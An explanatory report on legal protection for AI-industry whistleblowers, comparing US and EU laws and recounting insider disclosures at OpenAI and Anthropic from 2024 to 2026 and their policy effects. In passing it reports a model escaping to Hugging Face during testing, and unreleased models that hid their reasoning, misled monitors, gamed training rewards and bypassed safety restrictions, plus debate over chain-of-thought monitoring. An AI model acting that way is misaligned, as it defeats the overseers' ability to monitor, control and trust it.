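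The table shows whether each law would protect them. The New York and Illinois rows assume that they work in that state.

| Law | Researcher | Evaluator | Whom they could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Section 1102.5 | No: no violation of law | No: no violation, and the section covers only employees | Nobody, on these facts |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not: managing safety incidents isn't part of the job | Probably not: the law covers employees | Nobody, unless they count as covered employees and the risk is catastrophic |
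| New York, Section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition | A supervisor, or a public body after trying to notify the employer |
| Illinois whistleblower law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Only if state law treats the evaluator as an employee | A government agency or a superior |
| EU directive | No: no breach of EU law | No: no breach of EU law | Nobody, on these facts |
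| S.1792, if enacted | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, on the same conditions | The attorney general, a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a superior |

Both most likely work in California, where neither has clear protection today. S.1792 would give both clear protection. But if the evaluator worked for an outside testing organisation, the bill wouldn't protect them against the developer unless Congress adopted the AIWI and CARMA amendment.

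Small changes to the facts can affect whether the law protects a worker. If the company had promised monitoring in its published safety framework, the researcher could report a suspected violation of law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Section 1102.5 would then protect the researcher even though the whistleblower part of SB 53 doesn't. If the lapse could have let an intruder steal the model, both people could report a security weakness under S.1792 without showing that the company responded badly. Protection can also depend on how the worker describes the facts, which is another reason to see a lawyer first.

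### Danger or violation

The biggest choice in designing the law is whether to protect reports of danger or only reports of lawbreaking. Lawbreaking is easier to define than danger, and an employer can look up its legal duties in advance. If the law protects reports of danger, a judge with no training in AI may have to decide whether a researcher's fear was reasonable when other researchers at the same company disagreed.

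A violation test, however, would not protect people who warn about a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would protect an OpenAI employee who warned the government that a model under test could break out and reach Hugging Face. Courts have also applied the danger test for decades in cases about federal employees, and haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak. The argument for the danger test seems stronger, at least until more of the dangerous conduct is illegal.

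The danger test requires a "specific" danger, so a forecast that a company will lose control of its models within two years would probably not qualify unless the worker could tie it to a particular model or decision. No law discussed here clearly protects that kind of general warning.

Luskin proposes protecting workers who report that a company broke its own safety rules, without requiring them to prove that anything dangerous would follow. She thinks this would have covered the complaints about rushed testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni in 2024. However, a company could reduce its exposure by writing vaguer rules, so the proposal works best where another law sets a minimum standard for what the rules contain.

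### The press and secrets

S.1792 has no provision on talking to journalists or the public. AIWI and CARMA would protect public disclosure if earlier reports had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the worker reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. They would not protect the disclosure of classified information. The EU directive already protects public disclosure under broadly similar conditions, but only for disclosures about breaches.

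Federal employees already have some protection when they disclose information directly to the public, so Gitau and colleagues go too far in conceding that such protection would be unprecedented for American employees. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. Private companies would object that a condition as loose as "futile" lets workers decide for themselves when to bypass the authorities. Requiring workers to report to the authorities first, unless the danger was imminent, would meet much of that objection, but it would do little to protect workers who have good reason to distrust the agency in charge.

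A worker who talks only to officials may still be sued over trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives a person immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher in the example suspects no violation, so the immunity wouldn't apply. S.1792 would stop the employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement over a protected report, but the company might still argue that it could sue under trade-secret law, which doesn't depend on a contract. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger.

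LawAI recognizes that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a developer could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's secrets under the cover of whistleblowing. It suggests that reports go to a designated government office experienced in handling sensitive information, and notes that companies would worry less if this were the only protected route. But then one indifferent or politically controlled office could ignore or suppress every warning, so it seems wise to keep Congress as an alternative, as S.1792 does.

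### Frivolous claims

Employers also fear that someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work will file a safety report first and then call the dismissal retaliation. The contributing-factor test makes this easier, because the report only has to have played some part in the decision. A 90-day presumption would make it easier still. A company might then keep an incompetent engineer in a sensitive job to avoid a lawsuit.

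The main safeguard is that the worker must have reasonably believed the report. A company would also be well placed to rebut the presumption if it had records of poor performance dated before the report. Delay is harder to fix, since even a weak case takes time and money to defend.

Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law against fraud at public companies, suggests that lawmakers should worry at least as much about shutting out valid claims. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries. The figures don't show how many of the complaints had merit, but a dismissal on those grounds doesn't show whether the fraud was real.

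### Would cash rewards help?

All these laws try to compensate a worker for harm. A reward would go further by paying people for useful information, but S.1792 does not offer one. Luskin cites an analysis of Justice Department figures in which whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or around 70%, of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. The government therefore relies heavily on insiders, but the figures don't show how many would have come forward without a reward.

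*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) offers better evidence from 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. To see whether money mattered, the researchers looked at health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so money may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that money matters.

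In the same study, 82% of the employees the researchers could identify said that after reporting they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

The SEC runs the best-known reward programme, which pays 10 to 30% of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. At the same rates, a $50 million fine on an AI company would produce an award of $5 million to $15 million, several times the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI.

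Rewards also attract many reports that lead nowhere. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An AI regulator with a few dozen technical experts would have trouble sorting through that many. A worker might also delay a report, hoping that the violation, and with it the fine, would grow.

The larger problem is that the SEC's model works only when there is a violation and a fine to share. The researcher and the evaluator in the example would earn nothing, because no law was broken, and a reward scheme might lead insiders to focus on conduct that is illegal but less dangerous. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for valuable warnings, but officials would have to judge the value of a warning about a disaster that never happened, perhaps because the warning prevented it. For dangers that break no law, job protection and full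 compensation for lost equity look more useful than a bounty.

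## Insiders who spoke out, 2024 to 2026, and what followed

When insiders began criticising OpenAI in public in 2024, no law written specifically for AI workers was in force. The insiders could turn to general employment law, the press and each other.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreements (2024)

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team and tested GPT-4 by trying to make it misbehave. After resigning, he wrote on X that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can), according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*. He also revealed that his exit terms made his equity depend on a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Outsiders could check this, though they had no good way to test his judgement of the company. Other OpenAI workers took the company's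 contracts to the SEC.

OpenAI dropped the condition and later described milder terms.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August about the SEC complaint, which alleged "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements. He worried that the agreements were stopping staff from making legally protected reports to regulators. Whistleblower Network News reported that the five senators, led by Brian Schatz, who questioned OpenAI about rushed safety tests that summer also asked about the agreements. Neither letter established that OpenAI had broken the law.

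Nine months after his letter, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, whose sponsors complained mainly about restrictive agreements. Of all these cases, this is the clearest example of an insider's disclosure leading to a bill, although Congress still hasn't passed it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter (June 2024)

On 4 June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Techopedia counted seven former and four current OpenAI employees among them. Kokotajlo signed under his own name, but most of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous.

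They disclosed no particular incident. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that the dangers run as far as human extinction. Apart from the right to share confidential information when other methods of reporting had failed, they wanted companies to do the following:

- stop making or enforcing non-disparagement agreements
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board
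- support a culture of open criticism.

OpenAI told Techopedia that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". It mostly defended its record on releases, saying it had spent more than six months on GPT-4 after training finished and was holding back its voice and video generators.

It's hard to find a change that the letter clearly caused. OpenAI launched its anonymous hotline in April 2024, two months before the letter. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to give some employees an anonymous channel, but nothing shows that legislators took the idea from the signatories. Under OpenAI's January 2026 policy, staff still had no direct path to the board's safety committee.

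### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026)

Two years later, far more people were willing to sign a letter. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a letter in which staff at major AI developers called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, called it a petition to the US government.

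The number of signatories was the main news. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post in which Wang counted 1,385 signatories besides herself and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. If she was right, those companies employed about 14,000 to 17,000 people. People who sign a letter like this don't necessarily think their own employer is reckless. A mass letter gives each signatory some protection, since a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of researchers.

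The most important response came in September, when Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing AI research. Elon Musk also called for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to press ahead, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. President Trump hosted technology executives that month, and they agreed to a voluntary safety code of conduct, which didn't commit the government to any slowdown.

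The endorsements came about two months after the letter. By then METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face breach and another insider had resigned, so nobody can say how much the signatures contributed to the endorsements.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation (September 2026)

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". One disclosure led to another in his case, as he said METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had shaken him.

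Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sets out Coxon's argument. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who could see the danger kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

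His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Neither company immediately answered the AP's request for comment.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

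The statement about whether Anthropic has a plan deserves more weight than the probability, which is a personal forecast; other experts might give a very different number. Hubinger was unusually well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and he had strong professional reasons to give a more comforting answer. I think his admission is the most useful new information in the episode.

Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and he later introduced the ban with Greg Casar. Sanders had already been calling for regulation, so Coxon may have given him a good opportunity to act rather than changed his views.

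New York City moved faster. Council Speaker Julie Menin invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October about a package of AI bills, one of which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that the Council could subpoena them. The Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which hadn't responded. Coxon stood by his warning in his testimony, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

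Within a month of Coxon's first post, three companies appeared at a public city council hearing under threat of subpoena. A city council can do little about superintelligence, and no binding federal rule followed.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers (October 2026)

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang mostly raised their concerns inside OpenAI. They worried mainly about the chain of thought, the written notes in which many current models work through a problem before answering. Safety staff read these notes to see what a model is planning, and OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate the Hugging Face breach. In the summer of 2026, some AI company workers discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Such models might be more capable but would be harder to monitor.

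Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs, according to Hindustan Times. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

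Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the breach, and he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. Greenblatt was also working on that investigation, under contract to METR, so OpenAI had let him read its internal records before it suspected him of leaking.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI started a leak investigation and dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

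#### The researchers' account

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, denying that they were the source for The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had followed OpenAI's working norms and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes their statement that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

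They worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They recommended that OpenAI preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety field, and keep its promise to host outside safety auditors. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations.

Korbak wrote in a post that OpenAI gave him one reason, the way he communicated with METR, but no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote in a separate post that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied it and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three of them in writing, as KJZZ reported, though he expected that it wouldn't.

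#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their letter. They also wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

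The research leaders didn't describe the breach in their statement, explaining that they generally keep employment matters private and didn't think a public argument would resolve anything. They said OpenAI would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, which implies that they didn't regard the breach as one. They agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They praised all three researchers for being willing to speak up.

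#### The phone checks

The Wall Street Journal later described the investigation. In September OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The researchers had set some of those chats to delete messages automatically after a set time. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

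Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as one reason for the dismissals. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. In her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

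#### What remains unproved

Nobody has published evidence that any of the three gave Greenblatt a company secret, or that Greenblatt passed one to a reporter. All four deny it. There is also no published evidence that OpenAI dismissed the three for their views on safety. The timing hints at that, but OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and Greenblatt was an obvious person to ask about. If the relevant messages have disappeared, neither side may be able to prove what was in them.

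Balesni has raised a more innocent explanation, saying part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI claimed to have found a "pattern of misconduct".

The case also resembles that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises his account, in which he had sent the board a memo about weak security and the company told him that it wouldn't have dismissed him without the memo. Two disputed dismissals don't establish the pattern that OpenAI's critics see, but they do give current staff a reason to be nervous.

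The researchers have so far made more specific claims than OpenAI, so their account is easier to check, though not necessarily true. A court could order both sides to produce evidence. The reason for the dismissals would then matter a great deal, because SB 53 may protect a safety researcher who warns a superior about a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely report to.

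#### The letters from Congress

Lawmakers were already asking about what the researchers had warned of. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that changes to its models could make incidents like the Hugging Face breach harder to investigate. His first question quoted a remark that an unnamed OpenAI staffer had made to Time magazine.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. According to Constantin, they demanded that OpenAI promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and that it maintain its pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking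 to safety groups and oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

No reply from OpenAI appears to have become public by early December. According to Casar's follow-up letter (2026), the company had answered his first letter largely by pointing him to a conference talk, a blog post and reports that were already available. Democrats, as the minority party, can't force a company to say more. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that they will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, when they take control of both chambers.

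### May staff talk freely to outside evaluators?

The dismissals affect more than the three people who lost their jobs, because developers have started to let outside assessors work inside their companies. An assessor who sees only what managers choose to show may miss the most important problems. Employees can tell the assessor where to look, but only if they know they won't be fired for talking. Wang said she worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

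OpenAI has a serious reason to limit what outsiders see, since the design of a frontier model is among its most valuable secrets. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property during the METR investigation. Anthropic has the same concern. When it gave METR staff "employee-like access", it told its employees to share information with them except in categories such as model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. Employees can at least follow that rule, but it excludes the subject that troubled Korbak and Balesni, since a new architecture may make a model hard to monitor.

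The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September.

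Under the terms Apollo has described, it will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

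Suppose five engineers tell Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the system's logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the gap, then even if all five accounts agree, readers will learn only that the company declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives employees some reason to think that talking isn't worth the risk.

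A written rule could remove much of this risk. It could name the assessors and the subjects that staff may discuss with them, provide an approved channel that keeps a permanent record, and guarantee that nobody will lose their job for using it. If an employee were accused of leaking, the record would help show whether the accusation was true. Some staff might still avoid a channel that their employer could read, so the company would have to let the assessor hold the record.

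### The Axios report (24 November 2026)

The most alarming claims came from anonymous sources. On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling to control unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Testers reportedly sometimes found it difficult or impossible to control the systems.

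Axios' sources explained part of this by saying that more capable models can get better at gaming the rewards used in training, even by bypassing safety restrictions. Some sources thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Some employees also thought executives were "out of touch" with how serious the risks had become, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

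Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* also reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it would show how far a company's internal models can be ahead of what the public has seen.

Neither company denied the report in the replies that Axios published. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic also said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security.

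With two dozen sources, it is unlikely that one disgruntled person invented the story. But they don't show how common the view is, because worried people have more reason to call a reporter, and two dozen people would be less than 0.2% of the workforce implied by Wang's guess. The public also has no test records to clarify what "impossible" to control means. It could mean a model that resisted every safeguard, or one that kept cheating on a particular test.

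Casar said the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees. Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. By early December, neither statement had led to a hearing or a subpoena. Amodei and Altman did publish their essays calling for limits six days after the report appeared.

The table lists what became public in each case and what companies and officials did afterwards. The disclosures did not always cause the actions in the last two columns.

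| Case | New facts | Forecasts and opinion | Company concessions | Official acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI tied equity to a promise not to criticise it | OpenAI won't act responsibly in building AGI | OpenAI dropped the condition | Senators' letters; a whistleblower bill, not passed |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | No specific incident | Companies will avoid oversight; AI could cause extinction | None clearly due to the letter | None clearly due to the letter |
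| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,386 signatories, by Wang's count | Development is too fast for safety research | Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing | A voluntary code, with no slowdown |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Companies are gambling with lives; Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% | No formal concession from Anthropic | Sanders' ban bill, not passed; a city council hearing and one subpoena |
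| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | The phone checks and the dismissals; the alleged breach remains unproved | Less readable models would be more dangerous; the dismissals were a pretext | Agreements with four outside assessors | The Casar letter, with no public reply |
| Axios report, November 2026 | Models that hide their reasoning, according to anonymous sources | Training should stop; executives will put profit first | New release requirements at OpenAI; a pretraining delay at Anthropic | Statements only |

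## When a disclosure changes policy and when it does not

None of the disclosures at AI companies between 2024 and 2026 had led to a federal law by early December 2026. That isn't unusual, because a disclosure has to get through about six steps before it restricts what a company may do:

1. The press or officials notice it.
2. Somebody else corroborates it.
3. Legislators hold hearings, where they can question witnesses in public.
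4. Somebody has a bill ready that addresses the problem.
5. A majority passes the bill. In the US Senate this usually takes 60 votes out of 100, and the president can veto the result.
6. An agency enforces the law.

Even if a disclosure had an 80% chance of getting through each step, it would have only about a 26% chance of leading to an enforced rule. Real disclosures can also skip a step or go through them in a different order.

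*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, explains why the timing is so uneven. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government 247 times and found that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. Officials worry about a problem, specialists refine their favourite proposals, and elections or the public mood make some proposals easier to pass. A new law becomes likely when somebody connects all three during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates often have a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. An insider can supply the problem but usually has no control over the proposals or the political conditions.

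Thomas Birkland studied what opens such windows in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a "focusing event" as something sudden and rare that causes harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 is an example. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland also found that an event matters more when organised groups are ready to use it.

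The Hugging Face breach was a focusing event by this definition, but a weak one because it hurt few people outside the industry. A forecast like Jacob Coxon's is not an event, unless the resignation counts as one.

### Three older disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The first was a secret court order that made Verizon hand over the call records of millions of customers. The government confirmed the programme within a day or so, but two attempts to change it failed in Congress for lack of votes. In July 2013 the House rejected a proposal to stop the programme by 217 votes to 205, and in November 2014 a reform bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate.

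Congress had not changed the law in response to the documents, but it acted when the part of the Patriot Act that the government relied on was due to expire on 1 June 2015. In May, a federal appeals court had also ruled that this part never authorised the programme. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, almost two years after the first story. The act ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records but left in place most of the other surveillance that Snowden had revealed.

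Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, also had documents, as well as support from both parties. The Wall Street Journal began publishing them in September 2021, including internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. She testified in the Senate on 5 October. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, and the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. But the House never voted on it, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

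The European Union, by contrast, agreed on its Digital Services Act in April 2022, five months after Haugen gave evidence to the European Parliament. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2020, so her evidence did not prompt it, but legislators heard her while they could still amend the text.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Boeing factory that builds the 737, told the head of the programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and urged him to halt production. Boeing continued production. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Pierson testified to a House committee in December 2019, and a year later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending bill. The act required manufacturers to tell the regulator more about systems critical to safety and extended whistleblower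 protection to their staff.

Investigators blamed the crashes mainly on flight-control software and not on the factory, so their findings did not fully vindicate Pierson. Messages in which a Boeing pilot wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators were more relevant to certification. The insiders influenced what the law contained, but it took 346 deaths to get it passed. The law did not end the problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and accident investigators later faulted the regulator's enforcement as well as Boeing.

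The surveillance law Snowden drew attention to was due to expire, and the aviation bill followed two disasters and was attached to a spending bill. Haugen's American supporters had none of these advantages. These differences seem to explain the results better than the quality of the evidence, which was high in all three cases.

Famous cases are a biased sample, however. People remember Snowden, Haugen and the Boeing insiders because their disclosures got public attention. Suppose 1,000 workers disclosed something important, 20 made the front page and 5 of those prompted a law. Anyone who studied only the front pages would think 25% of disclosures led to a law, when the true rate was 0.5%. These three cases can show what sometimes helps or blocks a disclosure, but not how often disclosures succeed.

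### How far the reaction went in 2026

Coxon got through the first step more easily than any AI insider before him. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's more than 100 million views with the 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI's safety culture when he resigned in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a similar warning, reached about one million. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was much better than theirs and thinks the public was readier to hear it, because opposition to data centres had become the majority view during February and March.

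He also describes an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether a claim is true.

Corroboration came quickly too. Besides Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". But they weren't fully independent witnesses. Benton had been on the British mathematical Olympiad team with Coxon and had left Anthropic in late August to join METR, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

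The polls are weaker evidence of public opinion on superintelligence than some politicians implied. Sanders cited "a recent poll" in which Americans overwhelmingly wanted to ban it, but International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* doesn't identify the poll. The clearest 2026 figures are about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said it is not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Lichtenberg gives no sample size, and people can object to data centres because of their electricity bills rather than fear of extinction.

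The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 US adults a more relevant question in autumn 2025, and 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, so its wording may have favored that answer. The poll came almost a year before Coxon resigned, which suggests that many people already held this view. To measure his effect on public opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after September 2026.

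In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses competition with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* notes that the response included members who don't often take a forceful part in debates about AI. At least five federal proposals were in play that autumn:

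- the ban on superintelligence from Sanders and Greg Casar, announced days before Coxon resigned
- a bill that six House members from both parties had proposed in July, which would require independent security audits
- the AI Kill Switch Bill, for which Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's posts "exhibit number 739"
- Grassley's whistleblower bill
- a safety bill that Cruz was drafting with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

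None of the five proposals had become law by 4 December. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that her sources thought only the last had any chance of passing before 2027, and it wasn't finished. In Kingdon's terms, the problem got attention before the proposal most likely to pass was ready.

California was in the opposite situation, because its bill already had a finished text and a majority when the public started paying attention. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The posts can't have caused the law, since the legislature had to pass the bill before Newsom could sign it.

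The White House had also backed away from a stricter rule earlier in the year. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that in May the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried officials enough to consider reviewing frontier models before release. They did not need a leak from an insider to consider it. President Trump then weakened the plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders and his adviser David Sacks warned that the delay could help China. Senator Josh Hawley told Quartz that AI companies were copying social media companies' successful lobbying campaign.

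The midterm elections in November changed the fifth step more than any disclosure did. Once Democrats take control of Congress in January, they will decide which bills get a vote. But Trump remains president, and he has dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax". Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so a strict law would still need many Republican votes unless Trump changed his mind. It is also hard to tell from the result what voters think about AI, because people vote on many issues at once. Sacks had backed an operation worth more than $100 million to punish candidates who favoured tougher regulation, but its effect can't be judged from the national result.

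### The sceptics' case

Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI czar in the first year of his term, co-hosts the podcast *All-In*, where he criticised the reaction to Coxon. He argued that Coxon had given the public a forecast but had not revealed any hidden facts. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) published a transcript in French, in which the hosts ask for the data, reports or leaked information that would justify calling Coxon a whistleblower.

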